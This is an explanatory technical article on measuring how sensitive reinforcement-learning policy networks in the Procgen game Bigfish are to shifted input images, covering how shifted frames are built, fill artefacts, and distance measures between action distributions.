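# Measuring how sensitive a reinforcement-learning policy is to shifts in its image input

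## Policies that see images, and what a shift should leave unchanged

Translation sensitivity is how much a neural network's output changes when the content of its input image moves some number of pixels sideways or up and down, without turning or changing size. In reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, the output is often a set of probabilities, one for each action the agent could take next. In *Impoola*, Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) measured translation sensitivity in agents that play a video game about fish, adapting a method that Eric Kauderer-Abrams devised in 2017 for networks that classify images of handwritten digits. They measured it because a small change to a widely used network had made agents better at levels the agents had never played, and they suspected that the changed network depended less on where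 things were in the picture.

### From an image to an action

A policy is the function that turns what the agent observes into a probability for every available action. The observation here is a single colour image of 64×64 pixels with three colour values each, or 12,288 numbers. The policy network computes one raw score per action from them. These scores are called logits and can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

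p(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

where z_a is the logit of action a and the sum runs over all actions. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. With three actions and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same three probabilities, because only the gaps between logits count. The agent draws its action at random from this distribution, so the least likely of the three still comes up about one time in eleven. A shifted image can therefore alter how an agent behaves even if the most probable action stays the same.

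The policy networks that Trumpp and colleagues studied are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a small filter, often 3×3 pixels, across the image with the same weights everywhere and records how strongly the filter responds at each place. These responses form a new grid called a feature map. Later layers apply filters to the feature maps, and steps in between shrink them. Impala, a 15-layer design, turns a 64×64 image into 64 feature maps of 8×8 at the width Trumpp and colleagues used for most of their experiments. Impala unrolls these maps into one vector of 4,096 numbers, while their variant Impoola averages each map down to a single number. Fully connected layers then compute the logits.

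Trumpp and colleagues trained the policies they mapped with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which runs the current policy for a while, then adjusts the network to make actions that turned out better than expected more probable and those that turned out worse less probable. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move the probabilities far from their old values in any one update. PPO's objective has no term for shifted images, so if a trained policy gives the same output after a shift, the cause is the network's design or the variety of its training images.

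### Procgen and Bigfish

The fish game belongs to the Procgen Benchmark, a suite of 16 video games. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues at OpenAI built the suite to test whether agents learn a skill or memorise particular levels, and described it in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). A program generates every level, choosing its layout, its artwork, and where and when objects appear. In every game, the agent receives a 64×64 colour image and chooses one of 15 discrete actions.

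To test generalization, experimenters train an agent on a limited set of levels and then score it on levels drawn from the full range. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents overfitted small training sets in almost every game, and that closing the generalization gap could take as many as 10,000 levels. Trumpp and colleagues trained on 200 levels in the easy setting and 1,000 in the hard one. In both projects the agent sees one frame at a time, which simplifies a shift test because there is only one image to move. Cobbe and colleagues had also tried stacking several recent frames, but this made little difference to the scores. The benchmark is still in use. *Mode-Dependent Rectification for Stable PPO Training* (2026) reports PPO experiments on six of its games, including Bigfish.

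In Bigfish, the player starts as a small fish and grows by eating other fish. It can eat only fish smaller than itself, as measured by width alone. Touching a larger fish ends the episode. Eating a fish gives a small reward, and becoming larger than every other fish gives a large reward and ends the episode. The level generator controls when and where the other fish appear. The background image varies in style but does not affect these rules.

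The 15 actions are combinations of buttons. *Action-Adaptive Continual Learning* (2025) lists nine of them as the basic movements in Bigfish: stay, the four main directions and the four diagonals. All nine are defined relative to the fish's current position, not to a fixed place on the screen, and this determines the correct response to a shift.

### Fixed and agent-centred views

Bigfish has a fixed view, often called allocentric. The image shows the whole playfield, which stays still while the player's fish moves around in it. In an agent-centred view, often called egocentric, the camera follows the agent, so the agent always appears at the same place in the image while its surroundings move. People and networks may do best with different views. In the experiments of *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022), the artificial agents received agent-centred images because these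 help them generalize, but human players received a fixed view because players in pilot tests found the agent-centred one confusing.

Trumpp and colleagues classify the Procgen games by how the agent can move within the image. Caveflyer, Coinrun, Jumper and Ninja keep the agent at one spot. Climber, Fruitbot and Plunder fix its height but let it move sideways, and Bossfight allows it limited vertical movement. In the other eight games, including Bigfish, it can move freely along both axes.

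A fixed view gives the network more to learn. Ye, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization*, point out that the network must track a small blob of pixels to locate the agent, as well as learn what the agent's actions do. Charniak (2020), in *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes*, demonstrates the problem on a 7×7 walled grid in which an agent walks to a goal. The policy was a single layer with separate weights for every cell. If it is trained not to step left into the wall from the third row, only the weights for that cell of the wall change, and it learns almost nothing about the same wall two rows further down. When Charniak redrew the grid with the agent always in the middle, the wall appeared in the same input cell in both situations. With 16 training layouts, the share of unseen layouts that the agent completed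 rose from 28% to 90%. This policy is close to the worst case for a fixed view, because a convolutional network would share its filters across positions, at least until its last layers.

The type of view also affects how to interpret a policy's response to a shifted image. Moving every fish in a Bigfish frame eight pixels to the right usually gives a frame that the game could have produced. The same shift in a Coinrun frame puts the agent off-centre, where it never appeared during training, so a strong response might only reflect that the image is unfamiliar.

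### Invariance and equivariance

A function is invariant to a transformation if transforming the input leaves the output unchanged. For a policy π and a shift f, *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes this as π(a | s) = π(a | f(s)) for every state s and action a. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the Atari game Asterix, in which the player collects objects that appear on a stack of horizontal platforms. Suppose the player stands at the left end of one platform with a cauldron five steps to the right. If both are moved two platforms down and four steps along, the cauldron is still five steps to the right, and the sensible action is still "right".

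Equivariance means that the output shifts with the input. It is the right standard when an action is a location. Wang, Walters and colleagues (2021), in *Equivariant Q Learning in Spatial Action Spaces*, trained simulated robot arms to choose a grasp point in an overhead image of a work surface. If a block moves ten pixels to the right, the chosen point should too, whereas an invariant policy would still grasp at the block's old position.

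Training does not automatically make a policy invariant to shifts. Derstroff and colleagues compared agents that receive a list of object positions, measured either from a corner of the screen or from the player. Measuring from the player guarantees the same action probabilities for any two scenes that differ only by a common shift. On a suite of modified Atari games that neither agent had trained on, the agent with screen coordinates lost about 30% of its score, compared with 4% for the agent with player-relative coordinates. The modifications include more than pure shifts, and these agents read coordinates where a Procgen agent reads pixels, so the figures are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in Bigfish.

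### When the best action should stay the same

An image can shift for two reasons. In a camera shift, the whole view moves while the world stays the same. Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020), in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, trained agents on images shifted this way by up to four pixels, assuming that the value of every action stays the same. This assumption is plausible as long as the shift pushes nothing important out of the frame. In a scene shift, all the objects move together against a fixed background. The image then shows a different state of the world, and whether the best action should stay the same depends on the rules of the game.

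Wang and colleagues give the condition. Write gs for the shifted state and ga for the action after the same shift. The game must pay the same reward in both cases, R(s, a) = R(gs, ga), and its dynamics must agree too, so that taking ga in gs leads to a shifted copy of whatever a leads to in s. Given also that every shift can be undone, they prove that

Q*(s, a) = Q*(gs, ga)

where Q*(s, a) is the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less, that an agent can expect from taking action a in state s and playing perfectly afterwards. The idea is that the shifted game is a copy of the original: any plan that works in one has a twin that earns the same rewards in the other. For a grasping robot, ga is a different point on the table, and the result calls for equivariance. For a fish, "left" is still "left" after a shift, so ga is simply a. Every action then keeps its value, and the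 best action remains the best.

The shift must move all the objects together. If only the player's fish moves, its distances to food and danger change, and a good policy would react. The background can stay in place because it affects neither reward nor movement.

The result covers the values of actions but does not fully determine the probabilities a policy assigns to them. As Charniak notes, when two actions are equally good, any division of probability between them is equally good too, and training need not settle on a particular one. If "up" and "right" are equally good, a policy could favour "up" on one side of the screen and "right" on the other without performing any worse.

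The condition fails at the edge of the playfield. When a large fish closes in from the left on a player in open water, swimming right is a good escape. If the scene is shifted until the player touches the right-hand border, the player can no longer move right. The better choice is now up or down, and a policy is correct to change its action. Charniak makes the same observation about the walled grid, where a step left is wrong beside the left wall but may be fine one column over, and concludes that translation invariance "is not really right for Gridworld problems". This difficulty disappears when the grid has no edges. *Expert-Guided Symmetry Detection in Markov Decision Processes* (2021) describes a grid without obstacles that wraps around, so that an agent leaving on one side returns on the other, and there a statistical test accepted translation as a possible symmetry.

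Edges also have some influence at a distance, because a good player plans ahead. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) bounds the error in the estimated values when an algorithm treats a game as perfectly symmetric although the symmetry breaks in a few places. The error can reach every state, and it is at most the largest one-step error divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the weight of a reward that arrives one step later. At γ = 0.99, the setting Trumpp and colleagues used for PPO, the bound is 100 times the largest one-step error. This is a worst case, and the border should matter little to a fish in mid-screen with food beside it. Still, invariance in Bigfish is only approximate, and the approximation is better towards the middle of the playfield. Trumpp and colleagues accordingly used only frames in which the player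 was inside the central 22×22 pixels. That square lies 21 pixels from each border, so a shift of eight pixels, the largest they applied, still leaves about 13.

### The measurement in outline

The test needs no further training and no play beyond collecting the frames. The experimenter runs the policy network on a frame from the game and records the 15 action probabilities, then moves the fish by a chosen number of pixels horizontally and vertically over the same background and runs the unchanged network on the new image. The translation sensitivity score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, so it is zero if the probabilities do not change. The experimenter repeats this for all 289 combinations of horizontal and vertical offsets from −8 to +8 pixels and averages the score for each combination over many frames. The resulting grid of scores is the sensitivity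 map, with the unshifted image at its centre.

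## How the shifted image is made and how artefacts are avoided

A scene shift moves all the fish over a still background. It tests whether the policy acts the same way when the same arrangement occurs elsewhere in the playfield. A camera shift moves the background too, leaving the state of the game unchanged, and tests whether the action probabilities depend on where the picture is in the frame. A single-object shift moves only one object. If a larger fish is 12 pixels to the player's left and the player alone moves 8 pixels left, the gap shrinks to 4. A good policy should react to that, so a score near zero would be a bad sign.

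*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) also separates changes in how a state appears, such as camera settings, from changes in the state itself, such as the layout of a level. One of its grid-world experiments comes close to a single-object shift. The agent starts on the right side instead of at the bottom, while the target and the obstacles stay in place.

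In regrouped published results for a simulated robot hand, policies trained with a method called PIE-G succeeded about 86% of the time under training conditions, 60% after a strong recolouring of the scene and 16% after a strong change of camera. Policies trained with another method, VRL3, fell from about 90% to 0% under the recolouring but still succeeded 22% of the time under the camera change. The camera changes also turn the view and alter its width, so these figures do not measure the effect of translation alone. But they show that tolerance of one kind of change is poor evidence of tolerance of another, so a sensitivity score should be reported with the kind of shift used.

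### Filling the exposed strip

Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, notes that shifting an image loses information on one side and leaves a gap to fill on the other. In a 64×64 image, moving the content 8 pixels right exposes 512 pixels, an eighth of the image, and moving it 8 pixels right and 8 down exposes 960, nearly a quarter. The experimenter therefore has to fill in a larger area as the offset grows. If the scores rise towards the corners of a sensitivity map, the policy may be reacting to the movement, to the larger fill, or to both.

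The simplest fill is a constant colour, usually black. This is harmless if the background is already black, as it was for the handwritten digits shifted in *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kauderer-Abrams, 2018). On a patterned Bigfish background, a constant fill would add a long straight edge that never appears in the game, and convolutional filters often respond strongly to edges.

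Black fill also doesn't restore the content that a shift pushes out of the frame on the opposite side. To avoid losing features, Myburgh, Mouton and Davel (2021), in *Tracking translation invariance in CNNs*, added a six-pixel black border around digits and small colour photographs before shifting them by up to ten pixels. The digits have enough blank margin of their own to stay whole, but the photographs fill their original 32×32 pixels, so the longest shifts still cut off four rows or columns. A border at least as wide as the largest shift prevents this. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) normally fills the space left by a shift with black pixels, but also describes a "black canvas" setting from earlier work, which pads the image before shifting it so that cropping loses nothing.

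Not every policy network can accept a larger canvas. With an 80×80 image, Impala's convolutional layers would output 64 maps of 10×10, or 6,400 numbers, but its next layer accepts only 4,096. Impoola averages each map, so it could take the larger image, but the test would then no longer be the same for both networks.

The fill can extend the picture instead of using a constant colour. Kostrikov and colleagues padded their 84×84 training images by four pixels on each side, repeating the outermost pixels, and then cropped back to the original size at a random offset. This leaves no hard edge where the background is smooth, but it stretches any object that touches the border into a streak. Mirror fill instead reflects the picture at its border. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) shows a traffic-sign example in which the reflected background looks plausible,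 but warns that all padding adds content that was never in the scene. In Bigfish, mirror fill would duplicate a large fish near the border, and a policy would be right to avoid the copy.

Wrap-around fill moves the pixels that leave on one side to the opposite side. In an image of height H and width W, the pixel at row h and column w takes its colour from

row (h − Δh) mod H, column (w − Δw) mod W

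where Δh and Δw are the vertical and horizontal offsets and "mod" gives the remainder after division. After a shift of 8 pixels to the right in a 64-pixel-wide image, column 3 holds what was in column 59. Every original pixel survives, which makes this method attractive for studying networks. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, used it, together with filters that also wrap around, to separate the effects of the image border from those of the layers that shrink the feature maps.

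In a game, wrapping the image around can give a badly wrong result. A predator that leaves on the right reappears on the far left, on the other side of the player, and a fish that straddles the border splits in two. Wrap-around is realistic when the background is uniform and the object stays clear of the border, because wrapping the whole image then gives the same picture as moving the object (*Alias-Free Convnets*, 2023).

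Cropping the shifted image from a larger rendering avoids made-up pixels. The experimenter renders more of the scene than the policy needs and moves the crop window. Klee, Walters and Platt, in *Understanding the Mechanism behind Data Augmentation's Success on Image-based RL*, rendered simulated control tasks at 100×100 pixels and cut out 84×84, which leaves room to move eight pixels in each direction from the centre. Objects near the border still enter or leave the view, and even minor differences there can matter because, as Chaman and Dokmanić explain, each network layer amplifies them and spreads them further across the image. The method also has no obvious counterpart in Bigfish, where the ordinary image already contains the whole playfield.

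In some tasks the experimenter can ignore the border. *Investigating Shift Equivalence of Convolutional Neural Networks in Industrial Defect Segmentation* (2023) studies networks that label every part of an image, and compares the labels only for the part present both before and after the shift. A policy produces one set of action probabilities for the entire image, so no part of its output is unaffected by the border.

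### How much the fill can matter

In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) moved photographs by one pixel and counted how often a classifier's top answer changed. For one version of ResNet50, a common image classifier, the answer changed in 6.1% of cases when they moved a crop within a larger photograph, and in 20% when they moved a photograph embedded in a black canvas. They also shrank the embedded photographs to 100 pixels along the shorter side, so it is unclear how much of the difference the black fill explains.

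Training with a particular fill makes a network more tolerant of it. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) reports that classifiers trained with black fill and tested with mirror fill, or the reverse, lost a significant amount of accuracy. Mixing the two fills at random during training roughly matched the better of the two results. Training on randomly shifted images with repeated edges exposes a policy to the resulting streaks thousands of times, whereas ordinary PPO training never does. If the first policy does better on a test with repeated edges, part of its advantage may come from familiarity with the fill.

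A mathematical guarantee of shift invariance covers only a particular kind of shift. The network in *Alias-Free Convnets* gives the same classification after any wrap-around shift, and its accuracy on a large photograph collection stayed at 81.04% even at the most damaging offset the experimenters found. The guarantee does not cover moving a crop, because the object can leave the frame.

Shifting an image by a fraction of a pixel is more complicated because the experimenter has to compute new colours between the existing pixels. Whole-pixel shifts avoid this but can miss a weakness that fractional shifts reveal. In the same experiments, a network using Chaman and Dokmanić's method gave the same answer in almost 100% of cases after whole-pixel shifts and in about 93% after half-pixel shifts.

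When a real camera moves through a three-dimensional scene, nearby objects shift more than distant ones and uncover things they had hidden. No fill reproduces this effect. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* makes this distinction for occlusion. The difference matters for robots and cars, but hardly for a flat game like Bigfish.

### Stacked frames

Many policies receive a stack of several recent frames, because a single frame does not show how fast things are moving. All the frames in the stack must shift by the same amount. If a ball is at columns 30, 32 and 34 in three successive frames, it is moving two pixels per frame. Shifting every frame by five pixels gives 35, 37 and 39, which leaves the speed unchanged. Shifting only the newest frame gives 30, 32 and 39, so the ball appears to jump. A policy that reacted to this might be responding to the ball's apparent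 speed rather than its position.

Training methods that use random crops follow the same rule. *CURL* (2020), which trains a network to match different crops of the same observation, applies one crop position to all four frames in a stack so that the network can still relate patterns across space and time. Klee and colleagues keep their shifts consistent across three frames. *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment* (2020) also uses one crop for all frames within an observation, but it crops two successive observations differently when it trains a network to infer the action that led from one to the other. The problem does not arise for the single-frame policies in Procgen.

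### The Bigfish protocol

Trumpp and colleagues avoid the exposed strip altogether. They chose Bigfish because its game engine can draw the background and the fish as separate images. To make a test case, they take an arrangement of fish from an episode and place it over a background. This is the base image, and the policy network computes the reference action probabilities from it. They then move all the fish, including the player's, by the chosen offset and place them over the same background again. At each point (x, y), the new image has the colour

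F(x − Δx, y − Δy) if a fish covers that point after the move, and B(x, y) otherwise

where F is the image of the fish, B is the background, and Δx and Δy are the offsets. Because the engine draws the background in full, including the parts behind the fish, a fish that moves away leaves no hole. The distances between the fish also stay exactly the same.

The test uses only frames in which every fish is within the central 44×44 pixels, clear of a 10-pixel border. The largest shift is 8 pixels in each direction, so every fish stays in the picture, at least 2 pixels from the edge. Without this rule, a shift could remove a predator from view, and the policy would have a good reason to change its action.

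The player's fish must be in the central 22×22 pixels. This stricter limit keeps it away from the walls, where its best action can change, and reduces any effect of the image border inside the network.

At least one other fish must be present, because Trumpp and colleagues wanted to measure how the policy interacts with other fish. A player alone in open water has nothing to eat or avoid, so several directions may be equally good. The policy's preference could switch harmlessly between them, which would raise the score without showing much about how the policy handles food and danger.

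The frames come from different episodes to make the data more diverse, since successive frames of one episode are nearly identical. Trumpp and colleagues also place the fish over different backgrounds. A scene shift still changes the fish's contrast with the background as well as its position, so a dark fish that stood out against a pale patch may be harder to make out after it moves onto a dark one. Averaging over several backgrounds makes the result less dependent on any one picture, although contrast can still affect individual cases.

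The rules exclude any frame with a fish near the edge, so the test omits every moment when a fish is entering or leaving the picture. They also exclude fish too large for the central area, and are more likely to exclude crowded scenes than sparse ones. A map made this way therefore describes the policy's behaviour in mid-screen encounters better than its behaviour over a whole game. Trumpp and colleagues do not state how many frames or backgrounds they used.

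### Games in which the background matters

The protocol depends on the Bigfish background being purely decorative. The Procgen game Maze also has a fixed view in which the agent can move along both axes, but it is unsuitable because its walls determine where the agent can go. If the agent and its goal shift eight pixels to the right while the walls stay still, either may land inside a wall, or the route between them may change. A policy should then choose a different action, so a high sensitivity score would not indicate a fault.

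Moving the walls as well preserves the task, but if the maze reaches the edge of the frame, the earlier problem returns because some walls leave the picture and a strip opens on the other side. One possible solution, still only a proposal, is to build small mazes with a solid outer wall and have the game engine draw the same maze at different places in a larger frame. The policy would need training on mazes in varied positions. Otherwise, it would be unclear whether the test measured sensitivity to position or the effect of an unfamiliar layout.

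In the platform game Coinrun, moving the character alone could leave it hanging in the air or stuck in the ground. Moving the platforms with it preserves their relative positions, but the character then appears away from its usual place in an agent-centred view. In Plunder, where the agent moves only sideways, only horizontal shifts give positions that occur in play. The layer that moves therefore has to include everything that affects movement or reward, and the offsets have to keep the agent where it can be during play.

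The protocol also requires access to the game engine, because photographs and recorded camera images don't have separate layers. Cutting an object out of one leaves a gap where the background has to be made up, so the fill problem occurs again inside the image.

### Controls that separate artefact from shift

A quick first check for the layered method is to reassemble the fish and background without moving anything and compare the result with the game's own frame, pixel by pixel. Any difference comes from the reassembly. This check is a proposal; Trumpp and colleagues do not report such a check.

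The corresponding proposal for camera shifts is to apply the fill without moving the content. For example, a shift of eight pixels to the right exposes the eight leftmost columns, so the experimenter paints those columns in the original image and measures how much the action probabilities change. A change close to the one caused by the real shift would suggest that the policy is reacting mainly to the fill. The painted image can also replace the original as the reference, so that both images in the comparison have the same strip. Both versions need frames with no objects in the painted area, because the paint would hide objects that the real shift would only move.

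Comparing two fills has a precedent in image classification. Azulay and Weiss repeated their black-canvas test with an algorithm that replaced each black pixel with a weighted average of the picture around it. Doing the same for a policy is a proposal, and similar scores would not show that the choice of fill makes little difference. Suppose a policy gives "left" and "right" a probability of 0.4 each and "stay" 0.2. With black fill, "left" rises to 0.5 and "stay" falls to 0.1. With mirror fill, "right" rises to 0.5 and "stay" falls to 0.1. Both scores are 0.2, although the policy favours "left" with black fill and "right" with mirror fill. The experimenter should therefore also measure the distance between the policy's action probabilities for the two shifted versions, which is also 0.2 here. The choice of fill makes little difference only if that distance is small.

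Trumpp and colleagues already vary the background, and two proposed additions would make that variation more informative. The first is to report how much the score for each offset differs between backgrounds, as well as the average. The second is to change the background while the fish stay still, which measures how strongly the policy reacts to the background alone. If swapping backgrounds changes the action probabilities as much as an eight-pixel shift does, the altered contrast around the fish could account for much of the apparent sensitivity to position.

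## How two action distributions are compared

Several distance measures could reduce the difference between two lists of 15 probabilities to one number. The choice of measure can affect which of two changes comes out larger, and the measures respond differently to a policy that acts almost at random.

### The L1 score and total variation

Trumpp and colleagues use the L1 distance. If p(a) is the probability of action a for the base image and q(a) is its probability for the shifted image, the score is

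s = Σ_a |p(a) − q(a)|

where the sum runs over all actions. The score ranges from 0 to 2. It would be 2 if the distributions had no action in common, but softmax never outputs an exact zero, so a real policy can only come close.

Suppose a policy with three actions changes its probabilities from (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) to (0.50, 0.40, 0.10). The first action loses 0.20 and the second gains 0.20, so the L1 distance is 0.40. Each list adds up to one, so the total gain equals the total loss, and the L1 distance counts the moved probability twice. The total variation distance is half the L1 distance, here 0.20. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) uses it to track how fast a policy changes during training and describes it as the "moved probability mass".

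Total variation is also the smallest possible chance that two copies of the agent act differently when one sees the base image and the other sees the shifted one. This chance depends on how the copies' random draws are linked, which statisticians call a coupling. However the draws are linked, both copies can take a given action at most as often as the smaller of its two probabilities. In the example, both can take the first action 50% of the time, the second 20% and the third 10%, so they can agree at most 80% of the time. In the remaining 20% of cases, one copy takes the first action and the other takes the second.

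The two draws must be linked, because counting disagreements between independently sampled actions would mostly measure the policy's own randomness. In this example, two copies that draw independently would choose different actions 56% of the time, and 46% of the time even if both received the unshifted image.

Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025) use an equivalent definition in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*: the largest change in the probability of any set of actions. For a Bigfish agent, a score of 0.40 means that the probability of moving left, whether straight or diagonally, changes by at most 0.20.

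### KL divergence and its relatives

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares probabilities by their ratio:

KL(p‖q) = Σ_a p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a))

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. In the example above, the first action contributes 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.50), or about 0.236, the second contributes about −0.139, and the total is about 0.097 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.109, so anyone who reports a KL divergence has to state its direction.

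The direction of the KL divergence matters more when an action almost disappears. If a policy changes from (0.90, 0.10) to (0.999, 0.001), the L1 distance is only 0.20, half that in the first example. But KL(p‖q) is 0.37 nats, nearly four times as large as in that example, because the second action has become a hundred times less likely. The reverse divergence is only 0.10 nats. KL(p‖q) also has no upper limit, so a few such frames can dominate an average over many.

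KL divergence is popular in training because it changes smoothly, which suits gradient-based learning. In *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu et al. (2020) trained Procgen agents with a penalty on the KL divergence between the policy's action probabilities for an image and for an altered copy, such as a cropped or recoloured one. The distribution for the original image is the first argument of the divergence and serves as the target, so the penalty is largest when altering the image makes the policy very unlikely to take an action it would normally take.

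A small KL divergence also guarantees a small total variation, because the square of the total variation is at most half the KL divergence (Pinsker's inequality). In the first example, this caps the total variation at 0.22, close to the true value of 0.20. For this reason, Pedley and colleagues penalise KL divergence during training, although they express their guarantees in total variation.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence has the same value in either direction. It averages the KL divergences from each distribution to the midpoint between them, and it cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Raileanu and colleagues used it to test trained agents on all 16 Procgen games. They replaced the background of a training image with one from another game and left everything that affects play unchanged. The mean divergence was 0.25 for ordinary PPO, 0.19 for agents trained on altered images without the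 penalty, and 0.16 for agents trained with it. The Jensen-Shannon divergence never exceeds the total variation, so for PPO the mean L1 distance must have been at least 0.5. Changing only the background can therefore shift a large share of the probability, although these backgrounds differ more from one another than the ones within Bigfish do, and some contain trees or planets that resemble game objects.

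The Hellinger distance is the square root of 1 − Σ_a √(p(a)q(a)). It is symmetric and runs from 0 to 1, and it gives more weight than L1 to changes in rare actions. The table compares the measures on the two examples so far and on a near tie.

| Measure | Range | (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) to (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) | (0.90, 0.10) to (0.999, 0.001) | (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 distance | 0 to 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
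| Total variation | 0 to 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| KL, original first (nats) | 0 upwards | 0.097 | 0.37 | 0.0008 |
| KL, shifted first (nats) | 0 upwards | 0.109 | 0.10 | 0.0008 |
| Jensen-Shannon (nats) | 0 to 0.69 | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.0002 |
| Hellinger | 0 to 1 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.014 |
| Top action changes | yes or no | no | no | yes |

L1 and total variation rank the first change above the second, while Jensen-Shannon, Hellinger and KL (with the original distribution as the first argument) rank the second above the first.

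### Counting changes of the top action

The simplest measure is the share of frames in which the most probable action changes. It is very sensitive to near ties. In the last column of the table, the most probable action changes even though two linked copies of the agent would act differently only 2% of the time. The measure also doesn't count the larger shift in the first column, where the copies would act differently 20% of the time but the most probable action stays the same.

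The appropriate measure depends on how the agent chooses its actions. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, inspected the released code of twelve Procgen projects, including that of Trumpp and colleagues, whose PPO agents sample their actions during evaluation. The action probabilities themselves determine how such agents behave. A greedy agent follows a different policy because it always takes the most probable action.

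An agent can score very differently when it samples its actions than when it acts greedily, always taking the most probable one. Keshari trained PPO agents on eight Procgen games and tested the same networks both ways on unseen levels. In Miner, the agents scored 5.93 when sampling and 0.60 when greedy, compared with 1.17 for random play. Greedy play was better in Fruitbot, at 25.79 against 22.89. In Bigfish, greedy play scored 3.19 and sampling 2.82, a difference within the noise. Keshari tentatively suggests that greedy agents fail because a slight, arbitrary preference can make them repeat the same mistake, whereas a sampling agent eventually does something else. A map of top-action changes would therefore describe the greedy agent, which in some games plays very differently from the sampling one.

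### Why not compare the logits?

The distance between raw logits can be large even when the action probabilities barely change. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a change from (2, 1, 0) to (7, 6, 5) gives an L1 distance of 15 and leaves every probability the same. Subtracting each list's mean from its logits fixes this case, but the distance is still large for a change from (10, 0) to (20, 0). The L1 distance between the probabilities is then only about 0.0001, because the first action was already almost certain.

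Kauderer-Abrams compared the output vectors of digit classifiers and normalised the distances. Trumpp and colleagues argue that it is not obvious how to normalise these distances meaningfully for policy networks. Comparing action probabilities avoids this problem because they are on the same scale for every network, whatever the size of its logits.

*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that the L1 distance between two sets of probabilities is at most half the L1 distance between their logits. Nearly equal logits therefore guarantee a low score, but very different logits can also produce one.

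### Undecided policies score low

The scores of two networks are not fully comparable, even on a common scale. Suppose the logits for two actions change from (2, 0) to (0, 2). The probabilities change from about 0.88 and 0.12 to 0.12 and 0.88, and the score is 1.52. If a second network produces the same logits divided by ten, the ranking of the two actions also reverses, but the probabilities only move from 0.55 and 0.45 to 0.45 and 0.55, and the score is 0.20. In the extreme case, a policy that gives all 15 actions equal probability scores zero for every shift. Keshari found that such a policy earned 0.84 points in Bigfish, where the maximum is about 40.

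Greater confidence can raise or lower the score. If the logits change from (2, 0) to (1, 0), the preference for the first action weakens but does not reverse, and the score is 0.30. Dividing all the logits by ten lowers the score to 0.05, but multiplying them by ten also lowers it, to about 0.0001, because the first action is then nearly certain both before and after the change. No single correction factor can therefore remove the effect of confidence.

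Entropy, −Σ_a p(a) ln p(a), is the usual measure of how evenly a policy spreads probability across its actions. For 15 actions it runs from 0 to about 2.71 nats. Keshari's agents often spread probability widely, with average entropies after 8 million training steps of 1.79 nats in Starpilot, 1.97 in Bigfish and 2.57 in Heist. An even choice among about seven actions would give the Bigfish value. PPO encourages some of this spread with a small entropy bonus, which Keshari and Trumpp et al. both weighted at 0.01.

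Trumpp and colleagues do not report the entropy of the policies they mapped, and Keshari's entropy figures are a poor substitute. Keshari's Bigfish agents played badly and trained for less than a third as long as the easy-setting agents in the Impoola experiments. Entropy also does not always fall with training. In Keshari's longer runs, which used more parallel copies of the game, it fell to 1.58 in Starpilot but rose from 2.08 to 2.22 in Fruitbot. If Impoola's policies had higher entropy than Impala's, that would explain some of the difference between their maps. Impoola's policies could have had higher entropy despite their better game scores, because Keshari's Fruitbot agents played far above chance with high entropy.

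Reporting the average entropy next to each map would at least make the problem visible. A further proposal is to adjust each network's temperature, a number T that divides all the logits before the softmax, until all the networks have the same average entropy on unshifted frames, and then recompute the scores. A higher T gives a more even distribution. If Impoola's scores stay lower, the difference in average entropy does not explain them. However, the adjusted policy is no longer the one that plays the game, and a low T can make meaningless differences between logits look like preferences, so the matched scores should accompany the original ones.

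### Actions with the same effect

Many of Procgen's 15 actions are redundant in any one game. To find out which, Keshari took 400 states per game from random play and tried every action from a copy of each state. Two actions counted as equivalent if they led to the same images, rewards and episode endings over that step and the next four steps without input. Bigfish had nine distinct outcomes, Fruitbot four and Starpilot eleven.

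Bigfish has nine basic movements, counting staying still. The other six of its 15 actions probably do nothing, so seven actions would leave the fish still. Suppose a shift changes the probability of "stay" from 0.30 to 0.05 and the probability of one of the idle actions from 0.05 to 0.30. The score would be 0.50, even though the fish would behave exactly as before.

To exclude probability shifts between equivalent actions, the experimenter can add up the probabilities within each group of such actions and compute the L1 distance between the group totals. The merged score is never higher than the original, because opposite changes within a group cancel out. The difference between the two scores is the part of the sensitivity that has no effect on play. The experimenter can calculate it from the stored probabilities without running the network again.

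The size of this part in the published Bigfish maps is unknown. Keshari found that 33% of the entropy in Bigfish came from the spread among equivalent actions, but the share of a sensitivity score may be different. Merging equivalent actions changes the score only when a shift alters how the policy divides probability within a group. For example, if the policy always divides its probability evenly among the idle buttons, merging them leaves the score unchanged.

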